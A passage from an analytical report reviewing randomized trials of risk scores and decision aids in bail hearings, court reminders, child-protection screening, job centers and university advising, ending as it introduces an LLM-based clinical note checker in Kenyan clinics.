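Better decisions can therefore achieve very little. Among 100 people with a new-crime score of 5, the PSA moved about 13 from a signature bond to cash bail. If bail would deter 5% of those 13, the change would prevent misconduct by less than one person (13 × 0.05 = 0.65). A trial would need a very large number of cases to detect an effect that small. Even a tool that identified everyone whom bail would deter could prevent misconduct by only about five people in 100.

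The two explanations call for different remedies. The county could look for a better predictor if the scores were the problem, but if bail was the problem, even a perfect predictor would have made little difference, and the county would need to find an action that works. The second explanation bears directly on the argument for interventions over predictions because it describes a court that improved its information about people while its main response to them had almost no effect.

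The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence that outcomes did not change. The trial randomized who got the PSA, but commissioners decided who got cash bail, so estimating how many people bail deters requires assumptions that the randomization does not guarantee.

The result is also compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues' case for prediction in New York. They could treat bail as a forecasting problem because a defendant in jail cannot flee. Dane County's commissioners, however, were setting the terms of release, and whether a $500 deposit brings someone back to court is a causal question. If the 5% estimate is right, the county could probably require cash bail much less often, even without a risk score, and not see many more missed court dates.

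Another possibility is that the PSA changed too few decisions. In the interim data, decisions matched its recommendation in 70% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it, a net change of about one case in 18.

### The judge, the score and the two together

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the 1,891 first arrests to compare a judge alone, a judge with the PSA and the PSA alone. Their paper, published in 2025, still uses the interim data, and in an earlier version they described the results as an illustration of their method.

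The researchers left out later arrests because people enter the trial a second time only if police arrest them again, and the first decision may have affected whether they were rearrested. Those who return after a decision with the PSA may therefore differ from those who return after a decision without it. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (Jiang, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem.

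The judge's misclassification rate, which counts both mistaken releases and needless cash bail, was no lower with the PSA than without it. The PSA alone did worse than the judge, mainly because following it would have led to more needless cash bail. A large language model also did worse than the judge. Dane County therefore showed no complementarity, in which a person with a tool decides better than either would alone.

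The PSA's poor result partly reflects its harsh recommendations. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. Only 18% of people missed court, 25% had new criminal activity and 5% had new violent criminal activity. When misconduct is this uncommon, requiring cash bail from more people tends to add more errors, in the form of needless bail, than it removes by preventing mistaken releases. The comparison tests the county's framework as well as the scores, and a framework that recommended cash bail less often might have done better.

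In New York, by contrast, the simulated algorithm outperformed judges. Its designers had trained it on local cases and could choose how many people it would jail, while Dane County's PSA used a national score and a fixed local framework. The New York result also relied on assumptions about jailed defendants that Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid. Raji and Liu point out that the Dane County interim analysis covers only one judge, who may have been unusually good or bad at the job.

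### The same tool in Iowa and Utah

The Access to Justice Lab told Dane County it would report combined results from its PSA trials in several places, but it does not appear to have published them. Two of the trials were in Iowa, where Polk County adopted the PSA in January 2018 and Linn County followed in July. A document posted by Bleeding Heartland (2019), an Iowa politics website, describes a plan for two years of randomization and two years of follow-up.

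*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 9,855 cases from a trial in four Utah counties, counting only each person's first arrest. Judges there used a paper file to make the first decision about release, without a hearing. The file contained the charges and the arresting officer's sworn account, and judges could look up the defendant's criminal history online. Half of the defendants had a PSA in their file, and anyone arrested again stayed in the same group.

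The PSA recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases. Judges without the tool chose that option in 18% of cases, and judges with it did so in 24%. The tool made Utah judges more lenient overall, but they still rejected most of its recommendations for release without cash bail.

Imai and colleagues report rearrest rates separately for each combination of decision and recommendation. Combining them gives a rate of about 16% without the PSA and 17% with it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the figures are also compatible with an increase of about two percentage points.

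For anyone who thinks courts use too much cash bail, the Utah result is better than Dane County's. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which promotes research on the PSA, says most studies link the tool to more release without more missed court dates or new arrests. The Utah result fits that view, but many of those studies evaluate the PSA together with other reforms. The Utah trial assigned the PSA at random, so the increase in release without cash bail can be credited to the tool.

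The two trials also show that a tool's effect depends on what judges would do without it. Dane County's framework was harsher than its judge, while Utah's was far more lenient than its judges.

Imai and colleagues use the Utah data to examine what would change if courts considered the effect of bail as well as the risk. They add a fourth type, "backlash", to the safe, preventable and risky cases described earlier. In a backlash case, police would arrest the defendant again only if the court required cash bail. A risk score cannot distinguish preventable cases from risky ones, or safe cases from backlash. They propose a "triage score" that would estimate how likely a defendant is to belong to each type. A court would then decide how undesirable each outcome and each use of bail is.

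Those value judgments affect whether the PSA looks helpful. The more weight a court gives to the harm of cash bail, the better judges do with the PSA than without it. In some versions of the analysis, the best simple rule also requires much less cash bail once court dates missed by people who paid it are counted. This is what we would expect from the argument for interventions, but it comes from a statistical model, and Imai and colleagues have not built a triage score for courts to use. They also have to assume that they saw all the information that influenced the judges, which is more plausible in Utah than in Dane County because there was no hearing in Utah.

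### Reminding people to come to court

People also miss court because they forget the date or misunderstand the paperwork. A reminder can address these causes, while neither a risk score nor cash bail does.

In 2020, Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah published two studies of people in New York City who had received a summons to appear in court. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* describes the first, which tested a redesigned summons form that put the court information at the top and warned in bold type that missing court would lead to a warrant. The new form made people less likely to miss their court date.

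In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned people to get text messages or none in the week before their court date. The texts reduced failures to appear by about 21% on average. Messages that mentioned the consequences of missing court worked best, but simple reminders also helped.

In *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues tested reminders on people facing more serious charges. They randomly assigned 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, to get text messages or not. The clients faced felony, misdemeanor or supervision charges. Those in the reminder group got messages seven days, three days and one day before each court date.

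At the first court date, judges issued warrants for 12.1% of clients without reminders and 9.7% of clients with them. Reminders also reduced the share of clients jailed for missing a court date during the study from 6.6% to 5.2%. The 95% confidence interval for that reduction is 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points, so the effect on jail is less certain than the effect on warrants. Reminders cost about 60 cents per client per case, or roughly $24 for each client who avoided a warrant at the first date.

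Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also list five earlier trials, including the one by Fishbane and colleagues. The others are by Chivers and Barnes (2018), Lowenkamp and colleagues (2018), Owens and Sloan (2023), and Emanuel and Ho (2024). All six measured missed court dates or the warrants that followed:

| Trial | People | Rate without reminders | Change with reminders, in percentage points | Statistically significant? |
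|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chivers and Barnes | 946 | 22.5% | +1.8 | No |
| Owens and Sloan | 1,096 | 50% | −6 | No |
| Chohlas-Wood and colleagues | 5,709 | 12.1% | −2.5 | Yes |
| Lowenkamp and colleagues | 10,228 | 13% | −2 | No |
| Fishbane and colleagues | 20,234 | 37.9% | −9.9 | Yes |
| Emanuel and Ho | 30,870 | 21% | −8.2 | Yes |

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that some of the trials without significant results were too small. This is plausible for Owens and Sloan, whose estimate is large but imprecise, but less convincing for Chivers and Barnes. Their result implies a 95% confidence interval from about a 3.5-point reduction in warrants to a seven-point increase, which excludes reductions as large as those in the two biggest trials. Reminders probably work in many courts, but not equally well in all of them.

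Emanuel and Ho offered some people assistance from court staff as well as reminders. This worked no better than reminders alone, according to *Costs of Failure to Appear for Arraignment* from J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials of social programs. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that text reminders may not help people who lack transportation or childcare, and cannot reach those without a working phone number.

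The Santa Clara trial also showed, unintentionally, that a missing reply is a strong warning sign that a client may miss court. The messages asked clients to confirm that they would attend, and judges issued warrants for only 2.9% of those who confirmed, compared with 16.8% of those who did not. But the trial cannot show whether confirming makes people more likely to attend, because people who already planned to attend may have been more willing to reply.

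### Why the trials cannot be ranked against each other

Reminders have reduced missed court dates in several trials, while the PSA did not reduce them in Dane County. The trials covered different groups of people, so these results do not show that reminders would have worked better for the people in the Dane County trial. Everyone in that trial was in custody at the first hearing. It excluded people whom the police had cited instead of arresting and people who had already posted bail under a statewide schedule. People in the New York trial had received a summons, were free, and were mostly accused of minor offenses. More than a third of those without reminders missed court, so there were many more missed dates to prevent than in Dane County.

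The outcomes differ too. The New York trial measured attendance at one hearing. The Dane County trial followed people through their cases, including time some of them spent in jail, where a text message could not help them attend. The Santa Clara trial is a closer comparison because it included people facing felony charges. Reminders worked about as well for them as for people facing misdemeanors, but the trial still included only people with a phone number on file.

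Dane County also made text reminders more widely available before or during its trial, which may have left fewer missed court dates for the PSA to prevent. The change applied to cases with and without the PSA, so it does not bias the comparison between them.

The reminder trials support the idea that courts should look for actions that address why people miss court. They provide little evidence on whether to rank people by expected benefit, because a court can afford to text everyone. To compare the PSA and reminders fairly, a court could randomly assign each case to have the PSA, reminders, both or neither.

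## Randomized trials in child protection

US child-protection agencies receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect each year. They cannot visit every family, so they "screen in" some reports for investigation and "screen out" the rest. Researchers have run randomized trials of risk scores in at least three counties. In two of those counties, children seem to have done better when staff had the score, which is more encouraging than the result from Dane County's bail hearings.

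### A few minutes for each report

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a Colorado county where teams of about six social workers meet every weekday morning to review the latest reports. One worker reads out the allegation, and others look up the family's history. The team then has to agree on a response, usually in less than 15 minutes. It screens in about 30% of reports. A family whose report is screened out often never learns that anyone reported it. Grimon and Mills do not name the county, but Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), which uses a similar tool in Pennsylvania, identifies it as Larimer County.

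The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 on the chance that the agency would remove the child to foster care within two years. That chance was less than 0.5% for a child who scored 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research group at Auckland University of Technology, developed the model, which had an AUC of 0.76.

Most of the model's predictive power came from the family's past contact with child protection. The score summarized old information, nearly all of which workers could look up themselves. It did not use the new allegation, which workers had just heard.

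The county trained workers not to decide by the score alone. For example, a child with no history would get a low score, but state law requires an investigation if someone clearly alleges sexual abuse. A child with a long history might get a high score, but the team should not investigate if the new allegation does not describe abuse or neglect.

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Households were randomly assigned to groups with or without a visible score, and they stayed in the same group if they were reported again. Teams did not have to consult the tool, but they recorded the score in 73% of the cases in which they could see it. Actual use may have been higher, since some teams probably looked at the score without recording it.

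### Fewer injuries without more investigations

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from the whole state, covering emergency visits and inpatient stays. They counted visits starting 30 days after the report, because an investigation can itself lead to medical care in the first weeks. In the February 2026 version of the paper, children whose teams had the tool made 21% fewer visits for injuries, or roughly 13 visits per 100 children instead of 16.

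The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 6.5 fewer visits per 100 children. A 95% interval, the more common standard, would run from a slight increase to about seven fewer visits, so chance remains a possible explanation for the reduction.

The main measure is a "harm index" that averages six counts for each child, put on a common scale: high-priority visits, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, exposure to drugs or other substances, intentional injuries, and visits at which a doctor recorded maltreatment. The tool lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (90% confidence interval 0.009 to 0.091). Children in foster care scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher than other children, so the effect is about a tenth of that gap.

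Much of the improvement came from a few children. The tool cut the number of children in the worst 1% of the index by about two-thirds, but the share of children who went to the hospital at all, about 41%, hardly changed. When Grimon and Mills counted only whether a child had each kind of visit, not how many, the effect on the index was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Children who keep returning to the emergency room may be the ones an agency most needs to find, but an estimate that depends on so few of them is more exposed to chance.

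The estimated effect on injuries has shrunk as the paper has developed. An early summary, in the program for the American Economic Association conference session *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024), reported a reduction of 32%. The January 2025 version reported 29%. In that version, Grimon and Mills used hospital outcomes only for the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year, because they wanted at least eight months of records for each child before the trial ended and the county began showing scores for everyone. Their reasons are sensible, but the plan they registered in advance did not include this restriction. The 21% figure comes from all 4,681 children, some of whom they could follow for only a few months.

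Mistakes in running the trial add some uncertainty. A coding error overwrote the group assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers excluded. Another 80 moved from the comparison group to the group with scores. Under the extreme assumption that the children who switched had made no hospital visits, the reduction in injury visits would shrink from 3.4 to about 2.9 per 100 children and be less clearly different from zero.

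Teams saw scores for some families and not for others, so they could have applied what they learned from the scores to families without them, as a judge might in a bail trial. They could also have given families without scores less attention. Grimon and Mills compared days when the tool covered many of the other families with days when it covered few, and found no sign of either effect. This check would not detect gradual learning from the scores, which would shrink the difference between the two groups over time. The researchers found no effect among the last quarter of children to enter the trial, which could reflect such learning, but they suggest it could also be because they had only a short time to observe these children's hospital visits.

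The tool did not significantly change the share of children whose families the agency investigated, the share reported again (61% without the tool), or the share removed to foster care (3.5%).

### How a score can help workers who do not follow it

Teams with the tool did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, though that would be the simplest explanation. The 2024 summary described these teams as less likely to investigate high-scoring children and more likely to investigate low-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills later traced that pattern to 544 children whose reports had gone to an overflow group that did not use the tool. Once they excluded these children, investigation rates at each score were much the same with and without the tool.

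They argue instead that the teams got better at distinguishing between children with similar scores. Among children whose reports the teams screened out, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the tool, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The agency did not investigate these families, so the most likely reason is that teams with the tool screened out safer children. Among children whose reports the teams screened in, investigators found injuries in about 11% with the tool and 6% without it. The investigators did not get the score, so it is unlikely to have made them look harder.

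This explanation also assumes that investigations prevent harm. The two groups of children faced the same dangers on average at the start. If teams with the tool screened out safer children, they must have screened in children who were in more danger, and the investigations must have protected some of them. The trial randomized scores, not investigations, so the claim that investigations protected children is an inference.

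The teams' notes suggest how their discussions changed. With the tool, 63% of notes mentioned siblings or custody, compared with 59% without it. Words about timing, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", appeared in 69% of notes with the tool and 65% without it. Grimon and Mills think the score partly summarized a family's history, which left the team freer to consider the new allegation and who was looking after the children.

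The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, meaning those in which the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion took at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been to the hospital for a possible sign of maltreatment. In simpler cases the tool made almost no difference to harm.

The notes are weaker evidence than the hospital records because the researchers chose the lists of words and the differences are small. A team might mention siblings more often only because the screen listed a score for each child. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that any number on the screen, right or wrong, would have reminded workers to consider the family's history.

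Workers may also have chosen families partly by how much an investigation would help, not just by how much danger the child was in. For example, a child with a score of 9 might gain more from a visit if a violent adult had just moved in than a child with a score of 19 whose family a caseworker already knew well. The trial did not estimate how much each family would gain, so this remains a hypothesis about what experienced workers add to a risk score.

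### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

The algorithm did not decide cases for any group in the trial, because state law requires some investigations and forbids others regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the best result the algorithm could have achieved. They applied a hypothetical rule, which investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, to the comparison group, where workers had decided without the tool.

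These invented figures for 100 children show how the calculation works. Suppose that an investigation prevents half of a child's injury visits:

| Who would investigate | Children | Injury visits under the workers' decisions | Best case under the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers and algorithm | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Workers only | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| Algorithm only | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| Neither | 52 | 4 | 4 |
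| Total | 100 | 16 | 13 |

When the workers and the algorithm agree, using the algorithm would change nothing, so the recorded visits are used unchanged. For the 18 children whom only the workers investigated, nobody knows what would have happened without an investigation, so the researchers assume the children would have done just as well. For the 18 whom only the algorithm would select for investigation, the researchers have to assume how much an investigation would help, and they repeated the calculation for a range of assumed benefits.

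The method deliberately favors the algorithm. It assumes that no harm results from dropping the investigations the algorithm would cancel, and that the ones it would add prevent harm. The algorithm therefore can't do worse than the workers alone in this calculation.

Teams with the tool still did slightly better than the algorithm's best case, unless an investigation lowers the harm index by more than one standard deviation, which is twice the gap between children in foster care and other children. The difference between the teams and the algorithm was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that the trial shows complementarity. The evidence that teams with the tool did better than workers alone is moderately strong. But the trial shows only that the teams did about as well as a generous estimate of the algorithm's performance, so complementarity is likely but not established.

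The comparison also covers only one algorithm and one way of using it. A model that included the new allegation, or that predicted injury instead of removal, might do better.

Grimon and Mills also asked whether teams should have deferred to the score more often. When teams worked without the tool, children who scored 20 but whose reports were screened out had average harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with only 0.1 when teams had the tool. Teams with the tool had apparently already found many of the high-scoring children who were in danger. Requiring them to investigate every high score, or making investigation the default as Allegheny County does, would therefore have added many investigations and probably prevented little further harm. The estimate is imprecise because few children scored 20.

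### What 170 Black children can show

In the comparison group, Black, Hispanic and low-income children had more harm than other children, and girls had more than boys. Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool reduced all four gaps. The p-value in the table is the probability of a change at least this large if the tool had no effect on the gap:

| Group | Children in the group | Estimated reduction in the harm gap | p-value |
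|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 170 | 62% | 0.55 |
| Hispanic | 816 | 82% | 0.16 |
| Girls | 2,452 | 80% | 0.10 |
| Families receiving food aid | 2,977 | 55% | 0.17 |

None of these reductions is statistically significant by itself, so the paper's claim that the tool helped disadvantaged groups most has weaker support than its claim that the tool reduced harm on average.

The findings on investigations are similar. Without the tool, teams screened in Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. With it, the estimated gap was 13 points smaller, but the 95% confidence interval ranges from a reduction of about 34 points to an increase of about 8.

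Grimon and Mills emphasize the result for Black children with below-average risk scores. The gap for these children was 43 points without the tool, and the tool nearly closed it, a statistically significant change. But the change was not significant in the version of the test they had registered in advance, which used the full range of scores. It was also not significant when they used hospital records to fill in missing information about race, which the agency had not recorded for 29% of the children.

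The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites an earlier version of the study as showing that the tool halved the gap in investigations between Black and White children, but gives no confidence interval. The trial had 170 Black children divided between two groups, so its results are compatible with a large reduction in the gap, no change or a modest increase. The trial does give some reason to doubt that showing workers a score must make disparities worse.

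If the algorithm had decided alone, with the highest-scoring cases investigated, it would have screened in more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the tool. This finding is firmer than the comparison of harm because it requires only the scores, not a guess about what investigations would have achieved.

### More action on high scores in Northampton County

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, evaluated 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a risk score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, but changed little for those at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened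 racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

The score therefore seems to have worked differently in the two counties. Northampton's supervisors concentrated foster care and services on the children with the highest scores, which is risk ranking. Larimer's teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, but seem to have made better choices about which of them to investigate.

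One possible reason is that the staff were making different decisions. Larimer's teams were deciding whether a new allegation justified an investigation, and the law limited how far a family's history could count. Northampton's supervisors were deciding how closely to examine a case and what to do about it. A long history may be more relevant to those decisions.

The Northampton result is also some evidence that extra attention in child protection helps higher-risk children more, at least when the agency has services to offer. In Larimer, harm also seems to have fallen most among the fifth of children with the highest scores, according to the 2025 version of the paper. That would favor ranking by risk, but neither trial compared a risk score with a score that estimated benefit, so neither can show which would work better.

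### A trial with modest effects

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado. The county began a year-long randomized trial of it in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The Centre developed both tools, and both scored children from 1 to 20 for their risk of removal within two years.

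The county randomly assigned teams of caseworkers to see the scores or not. A family reported twice could therefore have one report reviewed by a team that saw the score and the other by a team that didn't. This design can show how a score affects the decision on a report, but it is less suited to measuring what happens to a child over many months. For that reason, Larimer kept each household in one group.

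The tool reduced the time spent on each referral by about 5%, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Its other effects were modest. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) suggests, based on transcripts of the teams' meetings, that this was because caseworkers seldom changed a decision to match the score.

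This does not necessarily contradict the Larimer result. A one-year trial in a single county can easily miss a moderate effect. The results also depend on which outcomes are measured. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman set out to study investigations, later reports, foster care and decision time, and the tool had no significant effect on any of these in Larimer. Grimon and Mills's trial would also have looked like a failure if they had not obtained the hospital records.

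### Which outcomes count as success

One advantage of measuring harm by hospital visits rather than later reports is that the agency does not produce the hospital records. Reports, investigations and removals partly reflect how closely officials and neighbors watch a family. A tool trained to predict removal could therefore match the agency's past decisions closely without identifying the children in most danger. The hospital records in Larimer gave some reassurance on this point, because children in the comparison group with higher scores went on to suffer more harm.

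Hospital records are still an imperfect measure of maltreatment. More than three-quarters of the Larimer children were allegedly neglected, and a hungry or unsupervised child may never see a doctor. Children who are not mistreated also get injured. Visits at which doctors explicitly recorded maltreatment were too rare to show a clear effect. Among children under ten, visits with diagnoses that specialists consider suggestive of maltreatment fell by about half, but this could have been due to chance.

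Parents who fear that a doctor will report them might also avoid hospitals, which would make a more intrusive agency look more successful. Grimon and Mills found little sign of this. Total hospital visits hardly changed, and neither did visits for less urgent problems, which families avoiding doctors would probably have cut back on first.

The fall in later reports in Northampton is harder to interpret. The score may have led supervisors to protect more children. But removing more children from their homes could also reduce reports without any improvement in how parents treat their children, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbor might have reported. Services might increase reports by bringing families into contact with more professionals who are legally required to report their suspicions. Hospital records, or separate results for children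 who stayed at home, would help distinguish these explanations.

People also disagree about whether more foster care is a success. Someone who thinks the agency leaves too many children in danger could welcome more removals among the highest-scored children, while a parents' lawyer could consider those removals the tool's main harm. Removal separates children from their parents, and often from siblings and friends, and some of the removed children would have been safe at home. A drop in later reports cannot show whether the protection outweighed that harm.

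The hardest version of this problem did not arise in Larimer's trial because removals and investigations did not increase. But Grimon and Mills also give little weight to the burden on families. In their mathematical model of the decision, underestimating a child's risk harms the child, while overestimating it only wastes the agency's resources. Their cost-benefit calculation also leaves out this burden. It compares public savings of $1.25 million, from about 20 fewer mistreated children, with about $280,000 for developing and running the tool for two years. They get the figure of 20 by assuming that every child whom the tool kept out of the worst 1% of the harm index would otherwise have become a victim of maltreatment, though many may have been victims already.

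In discussion groups about risk-scoring tools in child protection, 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others described the tools as widening surveillance, and some said the money would do more good if it went to families. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which summarizes that research, considers many of the concerns unjustified. A randomized trial with enough families can test some of them, such as the fear that scores must increase investigations of Black children, but it cannot determine how many needless investigations or removals are acceptable for each injury prevented.

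### The developers' part in the trials

A tool's developers help decide what counts as success, because they choose what it predicts. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of Allegheny County's tool, cites an argument from research into how governments buy algorithms that outside developers' design decisions can end up serving as public policy.

 In Larimer, the developers agreed the model's inputs with local officials, and workers contributed to the tool's design and knew what it left out.

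The Centre for Social Data Analytics also gave Grimon and Mills the scores and a record of which group each household was in. The trial was part of a wider research program led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who develop such tools. Grimon and Mills did the analysis themselves, with funding from a Princeton research center, and registered their plan in advance. The data on their main outcomes came from the state's hospital association, and the developers had no access to those records when they built the model.

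This is more separation than in some other research on these tools. In Allegheny County, for example, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein also co-wrote an evaluation, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman had no part in developing the tool they tested in Douglas County. Their trial had the least impressive results, but it also differed from Larimer's in design and outcomes, so the contrast is not evidence that the developers' involvement influenced the findings.

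## Randomized trials in job centers, universities and health care

In 2005, Swiss job centers tried out a tool that estimated what an official's decision would achieve, which none of the tools in the court and child-protection trials did. It predicted how each jobseeker would fare after each available program and recommended the one with the best predicted result. The trial was the most direct early test of advice based on treatment effects, but caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations.

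### A recommended program for each jobseeker

Swiss caseworkers meet each jobseeker about once a month. They can send jobseekers to a language course, a computer class or a temporary job scheme, and those who refuse lose benefits. By the early 2000s, several evaluations had found that these programs had modest or negative effects. Other research suggested that caseworkers matched people to programs no better than chance. The government therefore funded a trial of statistical advice, which Behncke, Frölich and Lechner describe in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (2009).

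The tool drew on the records of 460,442 people who had registered as jobseekers between 2001 and 2003. It predicted how many months of the next year a person would spend in stable work after starting each type of program, counting only jobs that lasted at least three months. Behncke and colleagues give this example for one jobseeker:

| Option | Predicted months in stable work |
|---|---|
| No program for now | 6.7 |
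| Computer training | 6.1 |
| Further training in the person's occupation | 5.7 |
| Language training | 4.1 |
| Temporary job scheme | 3.0 |
| Job search or personality course | 2.7 |

The difference between two rows is the estimated effect of choosing one option over the other. For this person, a job search course would mean four fewer months of work than waiting. The difference between waiting and computer training was too uncertain to rank one above the other, so the tool marked both as best.

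In each of 21 offices, the researchers randomly gave half of the regular caseworkers access to the predictions. They randomized caseworkers instead of jobseekers to avoid spillovers between one caseworker's clients. After a one-hour introduction, caseworkers with access could look up the predictions whenever they liked and could still choose any program. The tool also calculated recommendations for the other caseworkers' clients but did not show them to anyone.

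Excluding Geneva, where caseworkers hardly ever opened the tool, the trial covered 31,543 jobseekers. Caseworkers who could see the tool's top recommendation and those who could not both chose it within 90 days for 12% of their clients. Both groups chose at least one of the options marked as best for 29% of their clients.

Caseworkers with access looked at the predictions for only 37% of their clients, and 21 of the 142 caseworkers never looked at any. But low use explains only part of the result, because looking at a prediction had no clear effect on the choice of program or on employment.

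### Why caseworkers ignored the advice

The tool's recommendations differed clearly from what caseworkers chose without them, so Behncke and colleagues rule out prior agreement as the reason its advice had no effect. They suggest that caseworkers either trusted their own experience more or feared that a national version of the tool would take away their discretion. Canada had abandoned a similar system before trying it in the field, partly because front-line staff saw it as a threat to their jobs.

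Many caseworkers also had different goals from the tool's designers. In a survey, about 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main aim for low-skilled clients was to improve the client's personal situation. Another 35% chose lasting employment and 25% chose a quick return to work. The tool counted only months of stable work within a year. A caseworker who sent an anxious client to a course to rebuild his confidence might have understood the prediction and still had a reason to disregard it.

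The trial cannot show whether jobseekers would have done better if caseworkers had followed the recommendations. The estimates behind the recommendations came from past records, not an experiment, so they could have been wrong. Behncke and colleagues propose paying caseworkers to follow the advice during a pilot, which would at least let an agency test it.

US job services have sometimes given caseworkers less discretion. The program described earlier automatically refers claimants with high risk scores to services they must attend. Behncke and colleagues cite an experiment in Kentucky in which the program shortened the time people spent on benefits by 2.2 weeks. The experiment measured the effect of requiring attendance, so it doesn't show that the score picked the right people. A pilot in Michigan is more relevant because it compared targeted referrals of welfare recipients with random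 ones. Its evaluation suggested that targeting improved employment at a reasonable cost.

### Data-guided advising at 11 universities

Unlike the Swiss tool, Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), a program led by Georgia State University, provided extra staff as well as data. Each student in the program got a dedicated adviser, who usually started with no more than 150 students. The adviser drew up a degree plan with each student, received alerts when a student went off course, and got in touch to offer help. Students in the comparison group got their university's usual advising.

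The research organization Ithaka S+R evaluated the program at 11 large public universities. Its *MAAPS Advising Experiment* covers 10,037 students who started in 2016, all of whom had low incomes or were the first in their families to attend college. After six years, 70% of students had graduated in both the program group and the control group. Arnold Ventures' *Long-term follow-up of a randomized controlled trial*, a summary by one of the funders, notes that the program had no effect after four years either.

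The exception was Georgia State, where 68% of students in the program graduated, compared with 61% of the others. Liu and colleagues mention only this gain in their overview of predictive tools in education, which makes the trial sound more successful than it was.

In the table, "persistence" means that a student had graduated or was still enrolled at least half-time after six years. Ithaka S+R's results tables leave nine of the universities unnamed, but readers can identify each one by its sample size.

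| University | Students | Graduation rate without MAAPS | Change in graduation, in points | Change in persistence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia State | 964 | 61% | +7 | +4 |
| UC Riverside | 995 | 78% | −1 | −5 |
| Arizona State | 995 | 69% | −4 | −2 |
| Iowa State | 1,093 | 68% | −2 | −3 |
| Kansas | 1,082 | 62% | −2 | −1 |
| Michigan State | 868 | 72% | +1 | −1 |
| Oregon State | 854 | 68% | 0 | 0 |
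| Ohio State | 934 | 59% | −2 | −1 |
| Purdue | 908 | 82% | −1 | −3 |
| Central Florida | 974 | 77% | −1 | −1 |
| UT Austin | 370 | 83% | +2 | −2 |

Only Georgia State's gain in graduation is significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.018). With 11 universities, there would be about an 18% chance of at least one result this strong even if the program had no effect at any of them. But Georgia State had years of experience with this kind of advising and was the only university to continue the program beyond the third year. (Ithaka S+R gives both 2020 and 2022 as the year the program ended there.) The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about one point to 13.

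Nearly all of the gain was among Black students, whose graduation rate was 70% with the program and 55% without it. Among other students, the difference was one percentage point. Ithaka S+R suggests that Black students may have benefited partly because they got more advising, but the difference in advising was small relative to the gap in results. Black students had about 23 recorded interactions with advisers over four years, compared with about 21 for other students.

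### Alerts or advisers

The trial cannot separate the effect of the alerts from that of the advising, because students in the program got both. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of advisers' judgment in the Georgia State trial, points out that advisers identified students who needed support through meetings as well as alerts. An adviser who met a student regularly might have noticed a problem without an alert.

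At Georgia State, the added advising seems to have mattered more than the alerts. The university's usual advising already used student data and proactive outreach, though less intensively, so the comparison group also got some of the benefit of the alerts. The program mainly added an adviser with more time.

However, Georgia State's advisers did not contact students more often than advisers at other universities. Ithaka S+R believes that Georgia State stood out for the quality of its alerts and support services. Several universities had no working alert system in the first half of the program, or had one that did not notify advisers automatically, so advisers had to search the data themselves.

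But those universities often had trouble with the advising as well. At eight of them, students kept their existing adviser and were given the new one in addition. Some existing advisers questioned why the new ones were needed, and some students preferred the adviser they already knew. At four universities, between a third and half of the students in the program had not met their new adviser in person by the end of the second year. Six universities lost advisers or other staff, which left the remaining advisers with far more than 150 students each.

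A university could test what the alerts contribute by giving every student in a trial the same amount of adviser time and showing advisers alerts for only half of them. Without such a trial, the Georgia State result is evidence for a whole advising system at a university that was ready to run it, but only weak evidence for buying the software.

### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

A clinician who gets an alert during a visit can act on it immediately, whereas an adviser still has to reach the student. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Nairobi, developed a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' notes as they write them. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship and usually see patients without a doctor.

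AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, which looks for mistakes. A green mark means it found no concerns. A yellow mark means it has advice, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen until it is acknowledged by the clinician, who can then continue without changing anything.

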